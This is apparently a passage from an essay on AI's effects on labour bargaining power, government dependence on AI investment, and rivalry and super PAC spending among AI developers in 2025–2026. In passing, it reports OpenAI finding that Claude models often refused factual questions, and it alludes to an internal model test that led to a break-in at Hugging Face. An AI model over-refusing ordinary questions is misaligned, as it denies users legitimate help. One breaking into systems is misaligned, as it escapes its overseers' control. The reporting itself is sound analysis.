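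Even oil states still need workers. A strike by Iranian oil workers in late 1978 almost stopped exports, and the Shah left the country in January 1979. A government that drew its revenue from AI would be vulnerable to such a strike only while people still ran the data centres and power stations.

### A strike works only if the work stops

Suppose that a company earns $400,000 a day from its call centre and pays the staff $100,000. A strike that stops every call costs the company $300,000 a day after the wages it saves, or three dollars for each dollar the strikers give up. Now suppose that AI can handle 70 per cent of the calls during a strike. The company loses only $120,000 in income and still saves the wages, so the strike costs it $20,000 a day, or 20 cents for each dollar the strikers give up. (The figures are invented and leave out the cost of the AI.)

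American unions were losing members long before AI could replace workers. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026) puts membership at 10.0 per cent of employees in 2025, or 14.7 million people, down from 20.1 per cent and 17.7 million in 1983. Unions have recently recovered slightly. The Economic Policy Institute's *Union membership rose in 2025* counts 16.5 million workers represented by unions, the most in sixteen years, though some of them aren't members.

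The decline in workers' bargaining power affects the correction of AI harms as well as pay. In the hiring case, if employers need fewer office workers, the union will have less money to look for patterns of age bias.

Unions in a few industries have still won limits on automation. The dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts had the strongest position. Their three-day strike in October 2024 halted about half of the country's container trade, according to Transport Topics' *Port Strike Averted as Dockworkers Ratify New Contract*. It won them a 62 per cent pay rise over six years. The contract they approved in February 2025 also bans fully automated terminals and equipment, and requires employers to consult the union much earlier when buying new technology (Supply Chain Dive, 2025). In return, the union accepted limited automation linked to job guarantees. The ban lasts only until September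 2030.

Hollywood's writers stopped work for nearly five months in 2023. Under the contract they won, studios can't require writers to use AI or reduce a writer's credit by treating AI-written text as source material. The 2026 contract keeps these protections but adds little. According to the Writers Guild of America, a company that licenses scripts for training AI must notify the guild, which can then ask to discuss payment, but the contract doesn't guarantee any.

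The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, was on strike for 118 days in 2023. Its 2026 contract, as described in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*, protects the strike by forbidding studios to replace a striking performer with a digital copy. In a weaker clause on performers generated entirely by AI, studios say they don't intend to use them in human roles unless they bring "significant additional value", a phrase that an arbitrator may have to interpret.

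The most important dispute of 2026 took place at Hyundai, South Korea's largest carmaker, which plans to use humanoid robots in an American factory from 2028 and in other factories later. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, reported that the union wanted explicit assurances that new technology would not eliminate any jobs. More than 86 per cent of its roughly 40,000 members voted to strike. According to The Korea Times (2026), the union estimated that the company lost about 55,200 vehicles to the strikes.

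Hyundai's workers got a 4.1 per cent rise in base pay, large bonuses and a promise of 500 new hires. AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026) reports no agreement on AI beyond a commitment to discuss employment when the company introduces new businesses. Both sides also declared that robotics was essential to the company's future. So the union could stop production but did not get a guarantee against robots that had not yet arrived. It may have preferred to use its leverage on pay, since it was also bargaining over bonuses and retirement. It also can't stop work at the factory in Georgia, where the robots will start.

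AI has increased the bargaining power of some other workers. Samsung makes memory chips that AI data centres need, and membership of a union there rose from about 6,300 in September 2025 to more than 76,000 in April 2026. JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026) reports that the union won a deal on bonuses eight hours before a strike was due to start, after the labour minister stepped in.

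Strikes are less suited to slow job losses. In October 2026, a union of nearly 4,000 clerical and technical workers at Yale University complained of what it calls "passive automation". *Yale clerical workers say automation is eroding their jobs* (Deminne, 2026) reports the union's finding that the university's use of AI is shrinking the workforce without mass layoffs. Union members can at least notice when jobs go unfilled, unlike the people who might have been hired.

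### What the job figures show

By late 2026 there was little sign that AI had displaced American workers on a large scale, except possibly among the young. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) studied records from ADP, the country's largest payroll company. In occupations exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 16 per cent in relative terms, after accounting for problems at particular companies, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The number of jobs changed much more than pay did.

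Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 had not risen significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. This held even when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Both studies can be right, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop.

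Broader measures show even less. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* reports that Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment in October 2026. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 American workers that summer. About 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and three times as many said AI had helped them get a promotion or other advancement. Such a survey misses people who were never hired.

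These figures don't refute Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument concerns AI that can do most jobs, but they are evidence against the claim that what they describe has already happened. Bargaining power could fall before employment does, since workers who fear replacement may not ask for a rise. That should hold down pay, however, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that most of the change was not in pay.

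### What leverage would remain

People can vote whether or not they work. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI agents, answers the disempowerment argument by pointing out that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. Pensioners are good evidence for this, since they can't strike, yet governments in rich democracies are very reluctant to cut their pensions. Many voters are already worried. TechEquity's *AI & Jobs* cites a March 2026 poll in which 70 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56 per cent about a year earlier.

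Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but matter less as politicians came to rely on AI to advise them and write their laws. A government that didn't need its citizens' cooperation would also risk less by restricting their rights. That is a serious danger where courts and elections are weak. In an established democracy, though, voters who noticed what was happening could respond through years of elections before losing the power to do so.

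People also have leverage as customers and shareholders, but much of it depends on their earnings from work. People who lose their wages can't threaten to shop elsewhere, and the richest tenth of American households own most US shares. Professionals may keep their leverage for longer, especially where the law requires a doctor's or engineer's signature. Staff at technology companies have sometimes used their leverage on behalf of others. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and Google let it lapse. A company could more easily ignore such a protest if AI took over more of its engineers' work.

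AI may also make organising cheaper. A small union could use it to compare hundreds of contracts or translate leaflets into ten languages, which would reduce the costs that Olson thought kept large groups from organising. But employers can use the same tools to watch for organisers, and even a union with low costs has little bargaining power unless it can withhold something its employer needs.

### Taxing AI or sharing its ownership

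If workers earn a smaller share of income, governments can't raise as much by taxing work. Irwin and colleagues borrow a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that labour taxes can raise as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds to the tax. If ε is 0.5, the limit is 46 per cent of GDP when workers earn 60 per cent of income, and 18 per cent when they earn 20 per cent.

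To replace the lost revenue, Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage tax on the value of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes and for which developers usually charge. Each country would collect the tax on AI used there, so countries without AI developers would benefit too. The cloud companies that run the models would check the token counts, because developers could misreport them. Irwin and colleagues admit that models which users run on their own machines are an unsolved problem, and that countries with powerful AI industries might block the tax.

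They would also exempt AI that businesses buy from one another, to avoid discouraging investment. In the hiring case, an employer that had replaced its recruiters with the program would pay no tax, so the tax would do little to protect recruiters' jobs. Revenue also doesn't give anyone bargaining power. A government that depended on token taxes would want people to use more AI, much as an oil state wants to sell more oil. Kulveit and colleagues similarly worry that state payments in general would give the government economic leverage over the people who receive them.

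Shares in AI companies could give people a claim of their own. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in favour of taxing capital and using the money to "distribute ownership and wealth to citizens". In the quoted 2021 essay, Altman suggested that large companies pay 2.5 per cent of their market value each year in shares. If nobody sold, the public would own more than a fifth of these companies after ten years. The plan resembles the Swedish unions' proposal of 1976.

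Alaska has taken a milder approach, using a state oil fund to pay nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. In 1999, 83 per cent of voters rejected a proposal to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. The dividend had given Alaskans a shared interest, which they defended without a union to organise them. But in 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half during a budget crisis, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

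## 2025–2026: Governments' reliance on AI investment

Token taxes are still a proposal, but American officials already have reasons to want AI companies to keep spending. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts investment by AI-related companies worldwide at more than $1 trillion in 2026. Much of it pays for data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. If Lindblom was right, the companies behind this investment should gain structural power as growth, jobs and pensions depend more on it.

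### How much of American growth comes from AI?

Estimates of how much AI investment contributed to US economic growth in 2025 range from nearly all of it to almost none. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in software and information-processing equipment accounted for 92 per cent of growth in the first half of the year, although this investment made up only 4 per cent of the economy (Fortune, 2025). Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, thought AI investment had added "basically zero" to growth in 2025 as a whole, according to Gizmodo.

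They differ mainly because so much of the equipment comes from abroad. GDP measures what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $7 billion on chips made in Taiwan. Investment rises by $10 billion, but GDP rises by only $3 billion. Furman's method counts the whole $10 billion.

Economists also have to decide what counts as AI, because the national accounts have no line for it. Knightley's *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?* points out that information-processing equipment includes photocopiers and medical instruments. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, by Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) of the Federal Reserve, instead adds up software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjusts for trade in computers. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives their result for the first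 quarter of 2026 as 0.73 of the 2.1 percentage points of growth. In the third quarter the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026), but Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) found that AI investment and AI imports roughly cancelled out.

| Estimate | Period | Adjusted for imports? | AI's share of growth |
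|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | No | 92% |
| Knightley, broad definition | Year to mid-2026 | No | 50% |
| Knightley, narrow definition | Year to mid-2026 | No | 44% |
| Knightley, narrow definition | Year to mid-2026 | Yes | 36% |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Yes | 35% |
| Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | Yes | About zero |

Knightley's 36 per cent is probably the best guide, because it covers a whole year and the quarterly figures fluctuate with chip shipments. It doesn't measure how much the economy would have grown without the boom, though. Baker (2026) argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that AI has drawn construction workers and computer chips away from other projects, some of which would otherwise have gone ahead. But AI has also made shareholders richer, and Knightley estimates that they spend about $144 billion more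 a year as a result, or 0.44 per cent of GDP.

Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If companies spent as much in 2027 as in 2026, AI investment's direct contribution to growth would fall to zero, even if they cancelled no projects. This may make officials nervous about even a mild slowdown. In November 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, cited a report that AI investment accounted for half of growth and warned that a reversal would risk a recession.

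### Jobs, pensions and local taxes

Goldman's economists estimate that construction jobs exposed to data centres have risen 319,000 above their normal trend since 2022. As Lichtenberg notes, this work ends when a data centre is finished, so a politician who wants to keep the jobs needs another one built.

Pensions tie officials to AI more directly. State and local pension funds hold between $578 billion and $707 billion in AI-related companies, or 9 to 11 per cent of their assets, according to *'There is no escaping'* (John, 2026). 凤凰网's *32万亿美元市值背后* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg analysis, reports that more than 70 pension funds had about 44 per cent of their share portfolios in technology. This larger figure covers all technology companies and leaves out bonds and property.

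If the shares fall and stay down, public employers have to pay more into their pension funds, so they raise taxes or cut services. CalPERS, California's pension fund for public employees, owned Nvidia shares that would have been worth about $11 billion at their peak in October 2026 and $5.8 billion on 20 November. Private savers are exposed too, since ten companies make up 39 per cent of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The AI boom helped lift retirement accounts*).

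A few local governments depend on data centres for much of their revenue. Loudoun County in Virginia expected $1.3 billion in tax from them in 2026 (Sowers 2026, *Virginia pushes back on data centers*). Opponents say the tax exemptions cost more than the property taxes bring in. Even if they are right, the county can still gain, because it collects the property tax while the state bears much of the cost of the exemptions. The county therefore has good reason to defend an arrangement that may be bad for Virginia as a whole.

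### How dependence becomes policy

Tax breaks are the most common inducement, and 36 states offer them for data centres, according to Hong (2026) in *Big tech is investing millions in data centers*. They cost Texas more than $1 billion a year (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026, *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break*). Washington State introduced its exemption in 2010 to encourage the industry to grow in rural counties. In 2022, lawmakers extended it to the three counties around Seattle, which already had many technology companies (Robinson, *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*).

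The federal government has also helped in other ways. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 promised faster permits and fewer regulatory obstacles (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). The next month, the government agreed to take a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel. In November it lent $1 billion to help reopen a Three Mile Island nuclear reactor whose power Microsoft had agreed to buy. A government that lends to an industry or owns part of it stands to lose money if the industry shrinks.

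Officials have ruled out rescuing any particular developer. In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief suggested that a federal guarantee could help to finance data centres, though she later said that OpenAI was not asking for one. Sacks responded to her suggestion by ruling out a bailout and arguing that other developers would replace any that failed. His argument implies that the government depends on the industry as a whole rather than on any one company.

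Competition with China gives officials a second reason to hold back from regulating AI. In November 2025 President Trump wrote that AI investment was helping to make the American economy the hottest in the world, that state regulation threatened it, and that China would easily catch up unless a single federal standard replaced the states' rules. A month later he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The argument has some force, because a rule that slowed only American developers could reduce their lead. But it doesn't apply to every rule, since testing a hiring program for age bias, for example, would not help China build a better model.

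Appeals to national security do not always favour the companies either. Nvidia has lost sales in China because of export controls. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and a federal appeals panel upheld the designation in September 2026.

In 2025 California's legislature passed a bill that would have made data centres report their water use to their water suppliers, providing information needed to correct harms. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October, writing that California was well placed to support this infrastructure and that he was reluctant to impose rigid reporting rules without knowing their full effect on businesses. Officials rarely put such a reason in writing. It is still unclear how much the fear of losing investment influenced the veto, because companies had also lobbied against the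 bill.

Structural and instrumental power are just as hard to separate in Washington. Franzen cites a report that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, circulated wording that became a White House accord on AI in September 2026. The accord relies on companies' own safeguards and outside audits. Supplying the wording is a use of instrumental power, but few heads of companies that invest less could expect the White House to adopt what they wrote.

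### The market fall of November 2026

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and many of the winning candidates wanted to limit data centres. Two days later the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell by more than 5 per cent. According to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in* (2026), investors said the index fell because smaller data-centre companies were finding it harder to borrow, nobody knew whether AI would earn back what it cost, and the Democrats might delay construction. Analysts at UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30 per cent of the American data-centre capacity due to open in 2028.

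Much of this resembles automatic recoil. Nobody had to organise the selling, because each investor was trying to avoid a loss. The selling hurt teachers' pension funds that had taken no side on data centres, and it came before the new Congress had met. Companies also began to talk of leaving. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, saying that all the largest cloud companies were now considering whether to build outside the United States.

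But a fall in share prices does not necessarily mean that investment has fallen. Dan Ives, a technology analyst, still expected the big companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, although he thought that at least 10 per cent of planned data centres would never be built.

The slide had also started before the election. In the last days of October, shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 13 per cent in a day and Intel's fell 29 per cent, after disappointing reports to investors (Lang and Uberti, 2026, *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper*). On 5 November, shares in several data-centre operators fell more than 14 per cent, while Amazon's fell 2.5 per cent. This difference does not show whether investors feared a pause in construction or more expensive credit. A pause would hurt the operators most, but so would more expensive credit, because they rely heavily on borrowing.

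Even if the election alone had caused the fall, its size would be a poor measure of the damage investors expected. If investors had seen a 60 per cent chance of a Democratic victory and expected that victory to make shares worth 10 per cent less, prices would already have been about 6 per cent lower before the vote. The result would then have lowered them by only about another 4 per cent.

The Nasdaq lost 147 points, well under 1 per cent, one Monday that September after AI executives called for slower development (CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown*). Investors may not have believed them. In late November Nvidia's shares jumped 31 per cent in a day because its board had reinstated the chief executive. To show that market recoil changed policy, a researcher would need evidence such as an email in which a legislator drops a bill because shares had fallen.

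### Companies that build on AI models

A restriction on an AI model also hurts companies that have never built one. A quarter of American workplaces now use AI, according to Lichtenberg, though Soto and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that most use is still shallow. How easily a workplace could do without AI matters more. In Herrera's *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026), a technology becomes infrastructure when others organise their work around it and can't replace it without serious disruption.

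The following example of the Collingridge dilemma uses invented figures. Suppose a regulator finds a fault in a program that checks prescriptions and wants to suspend it for a month while the maker repairs it. The suspension would prevent $50,000 worth of harm at each clinic. In the program's first year, it would cost a clinic $10,000, because the pharmacists still know how to check prescriptions by hand. By the sixth year, the clinic has let most of those pharmacists go, and a month without the program would cost $200,000. The suspension would then cost more than it saves, so every clinic that uses the program has a reason to object.

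A government's ability to reverse course therefore depends partly on whether customers have kept a fallback. A clinic that still had two experienced pharmacists, or a licence to run last year's version of the program, could manage a suspension much more easily. A regulator could require such a fallback while the program was new and the clinic still had its pharmacists.

Dependence on a product protects it from a ban more than from milder rules. For instance, the employers in the hiring case would lose little if the program's maker had to test it for age bias.

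The AI boom also hurts companies in other industries, and some of them may want less of it. Intel expected a long slump in personal computer sales because AI had driven up memory chip prices. Baker reports that prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. Builders might object too if they can't find electricians because data centre projects have hired them all.

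### Why the leverage may not last

A company has the most leverage over a government before it builds. The economist Raymond Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. A government has to attract a mining company with good terms, but once the mine is open the company can't move it, and the government can ask for more. Data centres can't move either, but the computers inside cost more than the building and need replacing every few years. The owner can put the new ones somewhere else, and so keeps some leverage after building. Virginia's policy in 2026 fits this pattern. The state approved the country's first statewide tax on data centres' electricity but kept its billion-dollar tax incentive (Taylor, 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*).

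Companies can make states compete for data centres only while the states want them, and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in 2026 (Cameron, in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*). By August several states were repealing or narrowing their tax exemptions for data centres, which could raise the cost of building one by 7 per cent or more (Collins, 2026, in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions*). Washington's governor, Bob Ferguson, has proposed ending his state's last exemption, requiring operators to disclose their water and energy use, and barring public agencies from signing secrecy agreements about data centres. Companies could still build abroad, but those that have told Congress that America must beat China would struggle to justify the move.

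The leverage also varies by subject. It should be strongest on taxes, permits and electricity, which directly affect where companies build, and weaker on something like an age-testing rule, which would hardly change how many data centres are needed. Much of the investment comes from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent a large part of their computing power. A threat by OpenAI or Anthropic to stop building would therefore worry governments less, though the cloud companies build partly to serve those two.

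A lasting fall in AI shares could weaken the industry's influence over officials, because they would expect less growth from it and its companies would need more government help. It could also frighten officials into dropping rules, as Vogel's account of the 1970s would predict, though Smith's findings suggest the opposite. Officials are probably more likely to drop rules while prices are still falling, when a legislator may hope that withdrawing a bill will stop the fall. After a year of low prices, pension funds will have taken their losses, and withdrawing the bill would probably not recover them.

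## 2025–2026: Rivalry among the leading AI developers

Frontier developers compete for the same customers, and each employs people who could recognise a fault in another's model. A pluralist would expect them to expose one another's mistakes, which would help officials who are reluctant to look for problems in an industry they depend on. But the big manufacturers Galbraith described had tacitly agreed not to compete on price, and AI developers could reach a similar agreement not to publicise harm from one another's models.

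### When a rival will speak up

A developer can be a useful watchdog over its rivals only if it differs from them on the issue, knows about the harm, and gains by speaking about it. A company that shares a rival's fault won't want to draw attention to it.

In the hiring case, the ten companies whose programs mark down older applicants all fail the first condition. An eleventh company with a fairer program would meet it, and could detect the fault by sending the other programs invented applications that differ only in the applicant's age.

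Whether it gains depends on what happens next. Suppose that exposing a rival's fault would win a company $50 million in custom, but would also bring in rules that cost it $80 million. It would lose $30 million by speaking, so it stays silent. If the company already does most of what the rules would require, they might cost it only $20 million. It would then gain $30 million, so it speaks. (These figures are invented.)

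New rules are seldom certain, so the company has to weigh their cost by how much more likely the exposure makes them. It gains if

G > p × C

where G is the custom it wins, C is what the rules would cost it, and p is the increase in their probability. With the first set of figures, the company speaks as long as p is below 62.5 per cent. It may therefore expose a fault that looks peculiar to one rival, but keep quiet about one that could make legislators suspicious of the whole industry. Fear of retaliation matters too. If the rival could answer by exposing a fault that costs the company $40 million in custom, even the company that already complies would lose $10 million.

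In July 2025, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for releasing its Grok 4 model without a system card. Their employers already published system cards, so a rule requiring them would have placed little extra burden on those companies. xAI published a system card for Grok 4 the following month, though it may have planned to anyway.

That summer OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found some of OpenAI's models more willing than its own to help with simulated misuse, and OpenAI found that Claude models often refused to answer factual questions. Neither company had to fear that criticism would start a feud, because both had agreed to the exchange. But such tests cover only models that a rival can use, so no competitor could have seen the internal test that led to the break-in at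 Hugging Face.

### Two networks of super PACs

The developers' rivalry moved into elections in 2026, mainly through super PACs. These American political committees can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with the candidates they help.

Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, wanted light regulation under a single national standard. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The group supported Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

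Its opponent, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards and also had a committee for each party. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the network, but Anthropic (2026) stated that the nonprofit could not use this money to influence any candidate's election. The restriction may matter less than it seems, since a group whose public education is already funded can spend more of its other donations on campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

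The networks' policies were closer than their advertising budgets suggest. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) reports that both supported some safeguards, including protections for children. They disagreed most about preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject. Leading the Future wanted a national framework soon. Public First defended state laws, but its head, Brad Carson, accepted that a comprehensive federal law could replace them.

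Estimates of the spending vary widely. Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, counted $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, while a Bloomberg headline gave a total of $110 million. Several differences in counting can produce a gap of this size:

- Some totals count money raised and others money spent. In August the tracker showed $107 million raised but only $55.5 million spent in federal races, according to Jenkins (2026), in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*.
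- State races are separate from federal ones, and AI groups spent money on both.
- Groups in the same network pass money to one another. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Leading the Future moved $20 million to its affiliates, which a careless count would include twice.
- Some totals leave out one side. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, arrived at $29 million by counting only what pro-AI groups spent directly on candidates.

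Voters also had trouble finding out where the money came from. Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules (Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026)).

### The campaign against Alex Bores

The two networks spent most heavily on one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most powerful AI models. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul got legislators to weaken its reporting requirements and penalties. Leading the Future supported the weaker law but still opposed Bores when he ran for Congress, largely because he had pushed for the stronger version, as CNBC explains.

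Bores was running in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. By February 2026 the super PAC Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and Public First's Democratic committee had responded by spending $450,000 to support him (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026)). By the vote in June, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in total, making the race the most expensive House primary of the election cycle.

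Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state assembly member. The result is hard to credit to Leading the Future. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, notes that Lasher was already expected to win and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the city's former mayor. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you", and promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores.

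The spending may have been aimed at other politicians as much as at Manhattan's voters. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future wanted to warn legislators against regulating AI without the industry's input, and that Public First wanted them to know they could count on its help. Rivalry could do most for correction through this effect on legislators. A legislator who expects only an attack may drop a bill before anyone threatens her, as people in Gary did with clean air. If she also expects $15 million in support, she has less reason to drop it. Bores's defeat weakens the reassurance, though, since a cautious legislator may remember his loss without recalling that he was never the favourite.

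The advertisements did less to inform voters about AI. In Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called Chris Gober, a Republican, a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI (The Texas Tribune, 2026). In the Illinois primaries, AI and cryptocurrency groups promised to fight President Trump and only occasionally alluded to their own industries (Fortune, 2026). Two networks can therefore spend millions of dollars opposing each other without telling anyone about a fault in a rival's product.

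### What the win rates measure

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, one had lost, and two were still waiting for their elections. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and all except Bores had won.

A network can get a record like this by choosing candidates who would have won without it. Suppose it backs 20 candidates who each have a 95 per cent chance of winning and five who each have a 50 per cent chance. It should expect 21.5 wins out of 25, or 86 per cent, even if its money changes nothing. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, White (2026) argues that technology groups back near-certain winners partly to improve their win rates and partly to buy or reward loyalty.

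AI and cryptocurrency groups together met their goals in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91 per cent, but only 72 per cent of their money went to the winning side (White, in *Election results*). They had spent more heavily in some of the races they lost.

The AI groups then avoided most of the close contests in November. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The most they spent on such a race was $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points.

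The networks opposed each other again in one Florida district, where Leading the Future spent about $260,000 on the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First spent about $857,000 on his Republican challenger. Moskowitz won. Democrats took both chambers that year, and most Republicans whom either network had backed in close races lost, so these defeats are no better a measure of the spending's effect than the primary victories were.

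Campaign spending could still influence how the winners vote. The cryptocurrency industry spent heavily on the 2024 elections, and Congress then passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value. But in October 2026 Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

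### Chip exports

AI companies have also argued in public about whether the United States should allow exports of its best chips to China. Anthropic wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Altman said in August 2025 that he doubted such controls would work. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that developers use, has opposed many of the restrictions because they reduce its sales.

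The dispute between Anthropic and Nvidia over chip sales to China meets all three conditions for useful rivalry. In 2025 Anthropic drew attention to reports that smugglers had hidden chips in false pregnancy bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters, which Nvidia dismissed as tall tales. That November, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Two months later Amodei was still criticising the sales, comparing them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The financial tie did not end the criticism, whereas a record label may stop campaigning against AI-made songs once it can sell a licence.

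Officials heard two well-informed sides of an argument about smuggling and national security. They would not have learned anything from it about harm to job applicants or patients, which neither company had a commercial reason to raise.

### Two readings of Anthropic

Anthropic's support for regulation could come from concern for the public, commercial interest or both. When it announced its first donation, Anthropic (2026) argued that good policy would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency rules should spare smaller developers. By July it wanted governments to be able to slow or block the release of models that posed a serious risk of catastrophe. This power would apply first to companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and surveillance also put government business at risk.

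In October 2025, David Sacks at the White House accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators for commercial advantage. Rules that require what Anthropic already does would cost it less than they would cost its rivals, and tighter chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors. Anthropic also wants to stop other developers from training on the outputs of American models, which would protect its products. In April 2026 it set up a political action committee through which its employees can fund candidates, as many large corporations have done (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026)).

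Most of this evidence fits both readings. The proposal to let governments block models is harder to explain by commercial interest alone, although supporting a power that Congress may never grant carries little risk. The best test would be whether Anthropic supported a rule that was likely to pass and would burden it more than its rivals.

Lindblom expected partisans to correct one another while pursuing their own aims, so he would not have needed to know whether a company supports rules for commercial reasons or out of real concern for safety. The motive matters mainly for predicting when that support will end. A company with commercial motives will oppose the rules once they cost it more than they bring in, while one with a real concern for safety may support them for longer.

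### What the rivals agree on

Leading the Future and Anthropic both want private American companies to keep developing AI and stay ahead of China. Neither has campaigned for public ownership of the developers or for a limit on replacing workers with AI. Both also expect companies to deploy new models quickly, though Anthropic makes an exception for dangerous ones. It limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious software flaws, to selected organisations that could repair them.

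The split resembles Lindblom's division between ordinary and grand issues. Rivals argue about reporting deadlines, penalties and which level of government should write the rules, but rarely about who should own the technology or whether employers may replace their staff with it. They don't need to conspire to avoid these last two questions. On these, they fail the first condition, because a limit on replacing workers would reduce demand for all their products. The eleventh company in the hiring case would advertise that its program treats older applicants fairly, but it has no reason to point out that employers could have kept their recruiters.

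The pace of development is a partial exception. AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, even though slowing down alone would let competitors overtake them. A binding limit on all developers would remove much of that risk, so a company might support a limit it would never adopt alone. The company would still have to trust that developers in other countries, especially in China, were slowing down too.

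## 1977–2026: Whether firms shape the opinions that are meant to check them

Voters could ask who should own AI technology even if no AI company raises the question. Lindblom doubted that they would because of circularity, meaning that people learn much of what they want from the elites they are supposed to control. Michael Walzer, who reviewed *Politics and Markets* for The New York Review of Books in 1978, explained that companies pay for advertising and educational material praising free enterprise. This material influences what voters prefer, and voters then choose the politicians who regulate the companies.

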